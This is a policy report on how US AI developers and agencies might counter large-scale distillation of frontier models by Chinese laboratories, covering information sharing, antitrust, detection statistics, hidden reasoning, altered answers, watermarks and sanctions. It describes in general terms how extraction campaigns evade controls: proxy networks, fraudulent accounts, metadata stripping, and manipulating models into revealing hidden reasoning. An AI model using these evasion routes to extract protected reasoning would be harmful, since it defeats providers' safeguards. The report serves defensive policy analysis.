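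| Providers comparing results | Distillers that all of them flag | Ordinary customers that all of them flag | Share who are distillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 3,996 | 2% |
| 2 | 64 | 160 | 29% |
| 3 | 51 | 6 | 89% |

A provider working alone has 4,076 suspects, and 98% of them are innocent. It cannot close all those accounts without driving away thousands of paying customers. If all three providers compare their lists, they find 57 customers whom every test flagged, and nearly nine in ten of those are distillers. In general, the odds that a customer is a distiller after $k$ providers have flagged it are

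$$\text{odds}(k) = \frac{100}{99{,}900} \times \left(\frac{0.80}{0.04}\right)^{k}$$

The first fraction is the odds before any test. Each additional provider multiplies those odds by 20, because its test flags distillers at 20 times the rate it flags ordinary customers.

Limits on volume have the same weakness. If each provider investigates any group of accounts that sends a million similar queries in a month, a laboratory that wants 2.4 million answers can send 800,000 queries to each of three providers without triggering an investigation.

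The example makes two assumptions that favour information-sharing. The first is that the tests make unrelated mistakes, but a firm whose business is comparing AI models sends the same questions to every provider, so all three tests might wrongly flag it. The second is that the providers can recognise the same customer. If a laboratory buys access to each model through a different reseller, the providers have no common name to match.

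For this reason companies would need to share more than names. CNAS suggests sharing account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and "hashed" prompts, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A hash is a short code calculated from a text that does not reveal the text. The same text always gives the same code, so two providers can tell that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. But changing a single word gives a completely different code. To detect a laboratory that varies its prompts, the providers would need a method that also matches similar prompts, which would produce more false matches.

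### From the government to companies

An AI company can see accounts, payments and prompts, but it usually cannot see who is behind a reseller. Intelligence agencies might know, and could tell the company which resellers work for a particular laboratory, which servers relay the laboratory's queries, and how its staff learn that an account has been blocked. The NSA's AI Security Center is the obvious channel for classified information, since NSPM-11 gives it that role, while CISA and the FBI can publish general warnings.

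The main obstacle to sharing information is classification. Suppose the NSA learned about Moonshot's internal platform by intercepting messages. A detailed warning could reveal the source, and Moonshot would then stop using that channel. The agency can brief company employees who hold security clearances, but the engineers who block accounts may not have them. It can also give the company a list of addresses to block without explaining why, but the company then has to take the list on trust.

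In a 2013 precedent from ordinary cybersecurity, President Obama ordered certain agencies to share classified and unclassified information about cyber threats with the targeted companies, according to Open Legal Blog Archive (2014).

Funding and speed are also problems. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about attacks, said that CISA had been issuing fewer alerts, which he attributed to lower staffing and funding. The joint advisory appeared four and a half months after NSTM-4 and, by the agencies' own dates, more than a year after DeepSeek's campaign had ended. A provider could still use it to learn to recognise the methods, but a public warning that late is of little use for blocking accounts. The agencies may have told the companies more in private,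 and sooner.

### From companies to the government

The companies have most of the direct evidence, including account records, payment details, server addresses, and prompts. An agency that received this evidence from several rivals could combine it and warn each of them, without the rivals exchanging anything directly. It could also use the evidence to build a criminal case or justify sanctions.

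So far the companies have had no fixed channel for their public disclosures. OpenAI wrote to a House committee and Anthropic published a blog post. According to Just Security, the Model Theft bill would create a voluntary, confidential way for model owners to report to the government. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had already proposed an information-sharing centre for AI security threats, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The White House intended the centre mainly for critical infrastructure such as power and water, so it would need a wider remit to deal with the copying of models.

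The main worries about sharing information are liability and customers' privacy. Businesses put contracts, source code and medical records into AI models, and a provider that hands over their prompts may break its own promises of confidentiality. The Stored Communications Act restricts what many online services can voluntarily give the government. Its exception for protecting the provider's own rights and property could apply to distillation, but it is not settled how the act treats AI services. Foreign customers may also hesitate to use an American provider that sends records to the NSA.

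A company can avoid much of this by sending only technical details. Those may be enough to block a reseller, but investigators would usually want to know what the reseller asked for and who paid.

### Between companies

Rival developers share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the forum to share information to detect distillation that violated their terms of service.

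That cooperation was limited. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it.

The Forum also does not include SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, or any startups, according to Just Security. The NSA, CISA and FBI list Grok among the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot queried, which makes SpaceXAI one of the alleged victims. But SpaceXAI would be an awkward member because Musk has admitted that his company partly distilled OpenAI's models. Rival developers can be both victims of distillation and distillers, which gives them a reason to be careful with one another apart from any legal concerns.

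### What antitrust law forbids

The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as automatic ("per se") violations. They judge most others, including most exchanges of information, under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A defendant that loses a private lawsuit pays three times the damage it caused.

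Developers could cooperate against distillation in ways that carry very different risks. The ratings below are rough inferences from the general rules.

| What the rivals do | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Exchange server addresses and prompt fingerprints | Low |
| Exchange names of suspected customers and resellers | Moderate, since the names could amount to a customer list |
| Exchange prices, computing capacity or release plans | High |
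| Agree that none of them will serve a certain reseller | High, since it may count as a group boycott |
| Agree to delay or restrict the release of their models | Very high, since it resembles a limit on output |

The table also suggests why the Forum's members would discuss detection but not countermeasures. They exchange information when they describe a suspicious pattern, but if they decide together how to treat the customers who fit it, they are agreeing on whom to do business with.

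The developers' lawyers have a fairly good precedent for the first row. In 2000 the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for companies to exchange information about cyber threats. In April 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, extended the reassurance to everyone, declaring that antitrust was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". According to Cooley's *FTC and DOJ*, the agencies considered such sharing "very different" from exchanging prices, output or business plans.

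FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that this distinction causes the problem. The 2014 statement's assurances do not cover information that reveals business details or affects prices, and evidence of distillation often does. Unlike a virus signature, a full account of one distillation campaign would show a rival how much a large customer bought, which model it preferred and what it paid.

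The narrowest exchange of information would probably survive an antitrust lawsuit even now. Just Security acknowledges this, but adds that the rule of reason requires a separate analysis of each case and that cautious company lawyers will hold engineers back until the lawyers get a clear answer. The uncertainty is as much about enforcement as about the law, and it slows companies' response to attackers who can replace a blocked account within hours.

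### The safe harbour of 2015

Congress turned the opinion in the agencies' 2014 statement into law with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help each other deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. The act also protects companies from other lawsuits over such sharing and exempts the information they give the government from freedom-of-information requests.

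It is doubtful whether distillation counts as a cybersecurity threat under the act, which defines one as an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or the information on it. Extracting a hidden chain of thought arguably harms confidentiality. But the definition excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service, and breaking the terms of service is the clearest wrong that distillers commit. Developers could reply that the terms for business access are not consumer terms, or that creating false accounts and evading blocks goes beyond a breach of terms. The act also does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists, so its safe harbour would give the least protection to the measures that most need it.

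Experts disagree about how much the definition covers. Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing wording covers much of what companies need for AI, but he said Congress should "absolutely" add distillation attacks to it. Just Security argues that the act does not cover the current risks from AI.

The act's protections expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed them only through temporary funding laws. The latest of these moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The safe harbour was therefore still in force in early December. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to renew the act until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

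Members of both parties support a long renewal, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His Democratic counterpart, Gary Peters, has accused him of confusing the act with the agency CISA, which has the same initials. Daniel has seen little change in how much existing participants share, but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Most AI developers would be new participants.

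### The request for guidance

The quickest remedy would be a new statement from the Justice Department and the FTC, like their 2014 statement but about distillation. In late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000 and gave lawyers some reassurance. In February 2026 they asked for comments on what should replace the guidelines. Comments were due by 24 April, the day after NSTM-4 (DLA Piper, 2026).

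Several groups used the chance to ask for guidance on AI security, including RAND and the Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote both of the Just Security articles. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, pointed out in its comment that developers were unsure what they could lawfully share about distillation. The agencies had issued nothing by early August and do not appear to have responded since.

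Officials' public comments have addressed a broader request for cooperation between AI companies. In September the head of Anthropic asked for antitrust permission to let rivals slow the development of AI together. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Another senior official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). By October the administration was calling the companies' bid "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This dispute does not rule out guidance on distillation, but it probably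 makes the agencies slower to give any, because a modest request to exchange server addresses now looks like part of a much larger one.

Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan, the procedure that produced the reassurance of 2000. According to Just Security, this is too slow for AI because a letter often takes months. That objection is strong when researchers need to discuss a newly discovered danger the same day, but weaker for distillation, because the developers want a standing system for exchanging the same few kinds of data. One letter could cover that system for years, and the more than seven months between NSTM-4 and December could have been enough time to obtain it.

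Guidance shows companies what federal agencies intend to do, but it does not bind state governments or private plaintiffs. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced by two senators and two representatives on 23 July, would give firmer protection. It would let AI companies share information and help each other against listed risks, including distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. The Law Reform Institute advised the sponsors and supports the bill.

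The bill would also protect companies that agree to delay developing or releasing a model. This is relevant to distillation because holding back one company's model achieves little if a laboratory can query a rival's equally good one. But the provision ties information sharing, the least controversial kind of cooperation, to agreed delays, the most controversial kind. A bill that covered only information sharing would help less but would probably have a better chance of passing.

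### The risk to ordinary users

A presentation at AI Village, a group that studies AI security, points out that legitimate industrial use can look like distillation. Companies that share their suspicions therefore also spread their mistakes. In the example above, six innocent customers fail all three tests. A wrongly accused business could move to a competitor if each provider acted alone, but if the providers share a list, it may lose access to every leading model at once, without learning why or being able to appeal.

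Supporters of sharing reply that companies can exchange technical traces and leave out the content of conversations. The 2015 act also requires a company to remove personal details that it knows are unrelated to the threat. These precautions help, but internet addresses can identify people, and anyone who suspects what a prompt contained can hash that text and compare the result with the shared hash. The government may also use information it receives under the act to investigate fraud and trade-secret theft, so a mistaken report could have consequences well beyond a closed account.

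A sensible rule would have each provider respond to a rival's warning by checking its own records and then deciding for itself. That gives the customer a second check. It also lowers the antitrust risk, because companies that decide separately have not agreed to boycott anyone.

### The risk of a cartel

Large developers also have a commercial reason to cooperate. Their terms forbid customers to build competing models, so a system that identifies a Chinese laboratory could also identify an American startup. ProMarket warns that a defensive coalition of AI companies must not become a front for an illegal cartel, and suggests business review letters as a safeguard.

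Most of the antitrust experts consulted in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shared that suspicion. They were asked about coordinated slowdowns, and they generally opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One mentioned a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited a Supreme Court ruling against engineers who had defended a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure, and doubted that agencies are allowed to trade competition for safety at all. The ruling is a serious obstacle to an agreed slowdown, but it matters much less for sharing threat information, since a company that blocks fraudulent accounts faster does not compete any less.

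The July bill includes several safeguards against the formation of a cartel. To claim the bill's protection, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. It would also need internal controls on how its staff used a rival's information, and would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law. For distillation, the protection would cover only campaigns by the four named countries, so companies could not use it to share data about a domestic competitor.

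The bill would not remove the advantage that Forum members have over other developers. A startup outside the Forum gets no warning when a reseller that the large companies have just blocked moves on to the startup's less protected model. The bill would allow smaller developers to share information on the same terms, but it would not require the large ones to include them.

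## Standards for detecting and limiting extraction

Warnings from the government or a rival help a company only if it can find distillers among its own customers and act against them. In their joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three immediate actions to American AI companies: detect abnormal prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour; subtly alter answers to suspected distillers; and compare activity across model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators, which sell access to many companies' models through one service.

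The advisory is voluntary. CISA can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies about their own networks, but not to OpenAI or Anthropic. However, trade-secret law protects only owners who took reasonable measures to keep their information secret, so a company that ignored the advisory and later sued a distiller could have to explain why it had not done what three agencies recommended.

The agencies describe the campaigns using terms from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of hacking techniques used against ordinary networks. Each technique in ATLAS has a code, a description and a list of defences. An unofficial copy of the catalogue on the website PromptRiskDB lists this kind of distillation as "model extraction", with the code AML.T0024.002.

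Security teams already sort their alerts by such codes, so a cloud company and a model developer can use them to check whether they are seeing the same thing. SecureWorld also takes the choice of ATLAS as a sign that the government regards the campaigns as hostile activity rather than a business dispute. The agencies identified four methods that the catalogue did not yet cover: getting around regional and subscription limits, routing requests to many providers from one central system, automatically stripping identifying metadata, and choosing the cheapest path for each request.

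### Finding the accounts

The agencies suggest watching for accounts with far more usage than expected for their subscription, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business. Anthropic found some of the actors distilling its models through links between accounts, including shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

The links matter because a single account may look unremarkable. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days through almost 25,000 accounts, average about 26 exchanges per account per day. A programmer using an AI assistant could easily exceed that. Accounts active on a given day probably sent more, since some would have opened late or closed early. Even so, a per-account limit would have to be very strict to stop such a campaign. A cap of 13 exchanges a day would double the number of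 accounts the distiller needed and make the product useless to many paying customers.

Rate limits therefore mostly make extraction slower and more expensive, and they are least effective against narrow campaigns. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out that a distiller that wants a single valuable skill can concentrate its queries on that skill, while copying a model's abilities across many fields usually takes much more data.

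A behavioural classifier looks at what customers ask. The difficulty is that a single distillation query looks the same as a legitimate one, as *DistillGuard* (2026) notes. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, avoid this by testing a whole batch of queries at once. Their software converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar questions get similar numbers. It then measures how far a new batch differs from past ordinary traffic, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

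$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two queries from past ordinary traffic, $y$ and $y'$ are two from the new batch, and $k$ measures how similar two queries are. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many such pairs. If the new batch resembles ordinary traffic, the three terms cancel. If its queries are much more like one another than like ordinary traffic, the second term is large, the third is small, and the total rises.

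Liu and colleagues set the detector's alarm threshold by comparing batches of ordinary traffic with other ordinary traffic, so it needs no examples of earlier attacks. They tested it on fourteen pairings of attackers' queries with normal ones, covering four kinds of extraction, and compared it with adaptations of six older methods. They found it a strong baseline both for single users and for traffic that mixed several users, which is what a proxy network produces. But the detector measures how unusual traffic is and can't identify intent, so it could also flag a hospital group that starts sending thousands of similar questions about patient records.

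Identity checks target false accounts. Anthropic tightened its verification of educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people had most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. A stricter check also makes a later legal case easier, because someone who gets past it with false information has lied more clearly. It does not stop a reseller who passes under a real name and then sells access to others. There appears to be no public measurement of how much identity checks reduce extraction, and they burden every honest customer who has to hand over documents.

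### The problem of false alarms

Even a detector much better than the one in the earlier example of three providers will mostly flag innocent customers if distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers. Its detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 950 distillers and 9,990 ordinary customers. The chance that a flagged account belongs to a distiller is

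$$P(\text{distiller} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9%. Catching the last 50 distillers would hardly change this figure. What matters is the rate of false alarms, as the table shows for the same million accounts.

| Ordinary accounts wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged accounts that are distillers |
|---|---|---|
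| 1 in 100 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90% |

A provider can reach the result in the last row without a better detector or a rival's list by checking a different kind of evidence. If it checks the payment records of all 10,940 flagged accounts, and this second test is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, both tests will flag about 903 distillers and 100 ordinary customers. But the mistakes may be related, since a company that buys many accounts for its staff may pay for them all with one card, and its staff may ask similar questions.

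The true share of distillers is unknown and these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a provider should match its response to the strength of its evidence. One alarm might justify asking a customer for proof of identity, but closing the account or weakening the answers it receives requires more evidence.

OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026). It often removes a whole network of linked accounts together, as 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports. The number of bans does not show how many were correct. Removing networks is sensible when distillers can replace an account within hours, but the proxy networks that Anthropic described also carried requests from unrelated customers, who lose access too.

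### Hiding the reasoning

The defence with the best experimental support is to withhold the full chain of thought and show users a summary. In Lù and Reddy's web experiment, removing the teacher's reasoning eliminated about three quarters of the student's gain. OpenAI has since run a similar comparison on security tasks, training copies of one base model on either a teacher's exact reasoning or the summaries and final answers that users see. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the copies trained on the exact reasoning did better, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

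Hidden reasoning is still a target. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation to extract it that began by the first week of July. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models and did not break the company's encryption or get into a database. The report provides more specific evidence than the agencies did that someone was seeking reasoning OpenAI had tried to protect.

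OpenAI explained its response in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. It trains its models to resist such requests and uses classifiers to check what users send and what the models return. It also ties a model's hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed, so nobody can reopen it under a different pretext.

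O’Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI used six AI models as attackers, and the success rate for extracting reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to a brief, automatically written DoNews report.

These are large improvements, though smaller than the first pair of figures suggests. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a distiller would once have needed about two attempts for each piece of reasoning. It would now need 500 by the same route but only about 111 by the other. A distiller would choose the easier route, so its costs would rise about sixtyfold rather than 270-fold, which might still make a large campaign uneconomic. However, the assumption of independence is weak,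 because a distiller that finds a working method can reuse it until OpenAI notices.

O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it. When an AI agent works through a long task alone, its reasoning often gives the first sign of a problem, and a customer who can't read it may not stop the agent before it does damage. OpenAI can reply that summaries still show some of the reasoning, and that it can monitor the full version itself. But a summary may omit the sentence that would have alarmed the customer, and a customer who relies on OpenAI's monitoring has to trust a company that also wants to keep the sale. A provider could reduce the conflict by showing the full reasoning to customers whose identity it has checked, though it would then have to watch for resellers among them.

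### Altered answers

The agencies' second recommendation is the most contentious. According to SecureWorld, they suggest giving suspected distillers answers with shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or a varied style. These answers should still help a person but be less useful for training a model.

One way to limit extraction is antidistillation sampling. A language model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence, and this method favours those that should make the text worse for training other models while keeping it useful to a reader. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes a lighter version that corrupts the text's style.

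Research gives little reason to expect such methods to stop a capable laboratory. *DistillGuard* used one standard procedure to test a range of defences that change a model's output, measuring how well a student model still learned and what the distillation cost. It found the defences generally insufficient. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) tested antidistillation sampling against hypothetical attackers that differed in how many queries they could send, how much data they had and how they used the API. Whether the defence appeared to work depended on the attacker.

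*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the usual tests of these defences give a false sense of security because they leave out reinforcement learning. Researchers usually train a student model on altered answers and measure its performance straight away. A real laboratory would go on to reinforcement learning, which tends to remove any bad habit that lowers the student's score. Nobody outside the accused companies knows exactly how they train their models, but Lambert's observation that reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training suggests that the criticism applies to them.

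Altered answers could still be worthwhile if they slowed distillers down, but the agencies themselves report that the Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures. The distillers a provider wants to deceive are therefore more likely to detect the alteration than its ordinary customers are. A laboratory that scores every answer it buys will notice a drop in quality sooner than a small business that asks for help with a contract.

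The agencies advise companies not to tell suspected distillers that their answers are being weakened, because they would switch to another account. In the example above, a provider that secretly weakened answers for everyone its detector flagged would affect 9,990 ordinary customers in order to reach 950 distillers. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because a business that loses its account complains the same day, while one that gets shallower answers may never know and may act on a bad one. Since that business has paid full price, a provider whose terms do not mention the practice could also face claims of deception.

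SecureWorld points out that, now that the agencies have published the advice, any heavy user can reasonably wonder whether a provider is degrading their answers. Defenders of the practice can reply that closing accounts harms innocent customers more, and that giving them a different but correct line of reasoning does not harm them. This is a fair defence of changing an answer's style or line of reasoning, but a much weaker defence of reducing the depth of reasoning, because a model that reasons less will get more hard problems wrong.

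The agencies make an exception for AI safety researchers and outside evaluators, whom companies should inform of any changes. Otherwise an evaluator could test a weakened model for dangerous abilities and report that the real one was safe. The exception is right but hard to apply. Like distillers, evaluators send thousands of similar questions and ask for detailed reasoning, so a classifier will tend to flag them. Providers can only warn the evaluators they know about, which favours established institutes over a graduate student with an ordinary account. Distillers can also claim to be researchers, and Anthropic found people exploiting security research programmes, among other routes.

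### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark does not prevent distillation, but it can help to prove it afterwards. In one common design, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into two halves at each position in a text, and the model slightly favours words from the first half. Readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can count the favoured words and calculate

$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

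where $T$ is the number of words tested and $g$ is the number from the favoured half. Unmarked text should contain about 500 favoured words in every 1,000. A text with 560 gives a $z$ of 3.8, which would happen by chance about once in 14,000 texts.

A student model trained on watermarked text can pick up the same slight preference. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues detected this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false positive. The public case against the Chinese companies lacks a link between the answers they collected and the models they released, and this test could supply one. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so an independent laboratory with the watermark key could run the test.

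Watermarks have limits as evidence of distillation. A distiller can weaken the watermark by having another model rewrite the answers before training on them. Some watermarked text also reaches the open web when people publish their conversations, so a faint signal might come from ordinary web data. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* says that most watermarks change the distribution of a model's answers, which could slightly lower their quality for everyone. But a watermark applies to all customers, so the provider does not have to guess who is a distiller, as it does when it secretly degrades answers.

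### Comparing activity across providers

The agencies' third recommendation extends beyond model developers. If a laboratory buys access to Claude through a cloud platform or an aggregator, the developer sees the prompts but may not know who the customer is, whereas the aggregator knows who paid. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, some aggregators automatically obscure the user information a developer would need, and the laboratories automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

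OpenAI now shares signs of attack with others in the industry, DoNews reports. But SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not say who should organise the exchange or what legal protection participants would have. Antitrust law also makes rivals cautious about sharing information. Aggregators have less reason to help than developers, because distillers are good customers.

In her Senate testimony, Toner favoured sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse, because both also help against other dangers, such as hackers who use AI to write malicious code. She warned that some measures aimed only at distillation could backfire by drawing staff away from more serious threats or making American products less competitive. For example, customers who fear that a company is secretly weakening its model's answers can switch to an open-weight Chinese model. She also argued that companies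 must not use protecting their intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks from the government and the public.

### The proposal for NIST guidance

On 22 October 2026, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act. The bill would have NIST develop voluntary standards and best practices for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

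The bill defines an "entity of concern" as a foreign person or organisation headquartered in one of those countries or acting under the direction of a company based there. NIST's director could add others by name. The bill would also create a government and industry roundtable at NIST to write voluntary standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure. Harrigan imagines an "off-the-shelf set of standards" that reflects current threats.

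Harrigan made an economic case for the bill. He argued that China finds it cheaper to stay six to twelve months behind, copying American models for 5 to 10% of the cost, and could then overtake the United States if the American market falters. He did not show that China has chosen this strategy, and such a choice is hard to reconcile with the computing power that MiniMax and Z.AI use for experiments. Whitesides argued that each month's delay to China's progress gives another month to build safeguards. Neither argument depends on distillation being the core of Chinese development, but both are stronger the more it contributes.

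NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open models improve. As a possible starting point, CNAS (2026) defines unauthorised access to include using false credentials, or getting around a provider's technical, contractual, identity or geographic controls, to develop models for a foreign adversary. This definition is broad because "contractual" covers a customer who uses a real name but breaks the terms of use. In practice, a classifier cannot detect where a reseller's client has its headquarters, so defences designed for four countries would affect everybody who sends similar queries.

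There is no public sign that the House had acted on the bill by early December. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

NIST published a draft in January 2025 on the misuse of powerful models, which advises developers to manage the risk of model theft. Its catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, published that March, includes model extraction. CAISI, NIST's AI centre, has tested Chinese models. But neither body appears to have published finished guidance on how to detect large-scale distillation or when to alter the answers given to users suspected of it.

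Voluntary guidance can gain force over time. NIST's 2014 cybersecurity framework was voluntary for everyone until a presidential order in 2017 required federal agencies to use it. Government buyers can write such guidance into contracts, insurers can ask whether companies follow it, and courts can treat it as a measure of reasonable care. Guidance on extraction would probably help smaller developers most, since OpenAI and Anthropic already have specialist teams and a strong commercial reason to stop distillers.

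A binding standard would also cover developers that prefer not to pay for defences, which matters because a laboratory shut out of one model can switch to a less protected one. IAPS proposes minimum defensive standards and argues for precaution even though experts disagree about how much distillation helps. The research on altered answers shows how difficult such a rule would be to write. A requirement to "resist distillation" means little unless it specifies the attacker, as Libon and colleagues urge policymakers to do. A detailed list of required defences would let distillers know what to expect and could soon be out of date. A regulator could more easily enforce procedures that an inspector can check, such as verifying large customers, keeping records of suspicious traffic and giving anyone whose account a company restricts a way to appeal.

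## Proposals to hold foreign actors accountable

Better defences make distillation more expensive, but a laboratory that gets past them keeps the answers it has collected. Penalties are meant to deter laboratories by making them expect to lose more than they gain. In NSTM-4, Kratsios promised only to "explore" such measures. By early December 2026, the government had publicly accused six Chinese companies, but it does not appear to have punished any of them for distillation.

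### The available penalties

The government already has most of the penalties under discussion. The table runs from the mildest to the harshest.

| Measure | Effect on the company | Who else it hurts | Used over distillation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public naming | Harms its reputation with customers and investors | Businesses that rely on its models | Yes, in July and September 2026 |
| Diplomatic protest | Puts pressure on its government and warns others | Other negotiations with that government | Yes, in April 2026 |
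| Ban on American investment | Cuts off American capital | American investors | No |
| Entity List | Cuts off American goods, software and technology | American suppliers | No |
| Blocking sanctions | Freezes assets within American reach and bars nearly all dealings | American customers, cloud companies, banks and shareholders | No |

Publicly naming a company accused of stealing AI models takes little government effort. Banks and cautious corporate customers may avoid a company that three federal agencies have accused, but a company that sells mainly in China or gives its models away has less business to lose. Naming a company is also risky if the evidence is weak. In 2021, a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from blacklisting the phone maker Xiaomi because the evidence was too weak. An accused company's lawyers would look for mistakes like the wrong dates in the September advisory.

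The State Department sent its cable to diplomats and its protest to Beijing on 24 April, the day after NSTM-4. According to Just Security, the department's warnings to other governments concerned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The warnings are meant to secure local help, which the United States needs to shut down resellers operating outside China.

Early evidence suggests that these mild measures did not stop distillation, though there might have been more without them. Anthropic dates Alibaba's alleged campaign from 22 April to 5 June, so most of it took place after the memorandum and the protest. Anthropic had named Moonshot in February, and the White House says that Moonshot later distilled Fable 5, which went on sale in June.

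The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, the law behind the October sanctions in the Ding case, requires the president to choose at least five penalties for each offender from a list of twelve. The list includes an investment ban, an Entity List entry and a full asset freeze, so the response can range from mild to very harsh. The president can waive the penalties in the national interest.

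IAPS recommends that the White House consider using this act against distillers. The difficulty is that the act covers "trade secrets", and no court has decided whether a model's answers can reveal one. The government could impose sanctions without persuading a jury, but a sanctioned company could challenge the decision. The safest first case would be against a company that had extracted a model's hidden reasoning.

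### Why a listed company can still query a model

Once a company is on the Entity List, suppliers need a licence to send it goods, software or technology covered by American export rules. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes these licences as hard to get. The Bureau of Industry and Security can add a company without proving a crime, but it needs specific facts that give it reasonable cause to believe the company is acting against American security or foreign policy.

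The Commerce Department has generally treated remote use of software differently from a shipment of the software itself. Someone who queries Claude buys a service and receives only text, so placing a company on the Entity List does not by itself make it illegal to sell that company access to Claude. A legal ban on such sales would also have little effect on buyers who hide their identity. Anthropic already refuses to sell to China, and the accused laboratories allegedly bought access under other names.

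BIS put Z.AI, one of the six accused companies, on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that it had helped to modernise China's military. If the September advisory is right that Z.AI was distilling American models by the middle of 2026, the listing did not stop it. The listing may even have encouraged the distillation, because a company with fewer chips has more reason to look for training methods that need less computing power.

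Listing can still deprive a company of servers, ordinary chips and engineering software, and it tends to drive away banks and partners that have no legal duty to leave. But Chinese companies already need a licence for the most powerful American chips, so they have less to lose than a European company would.

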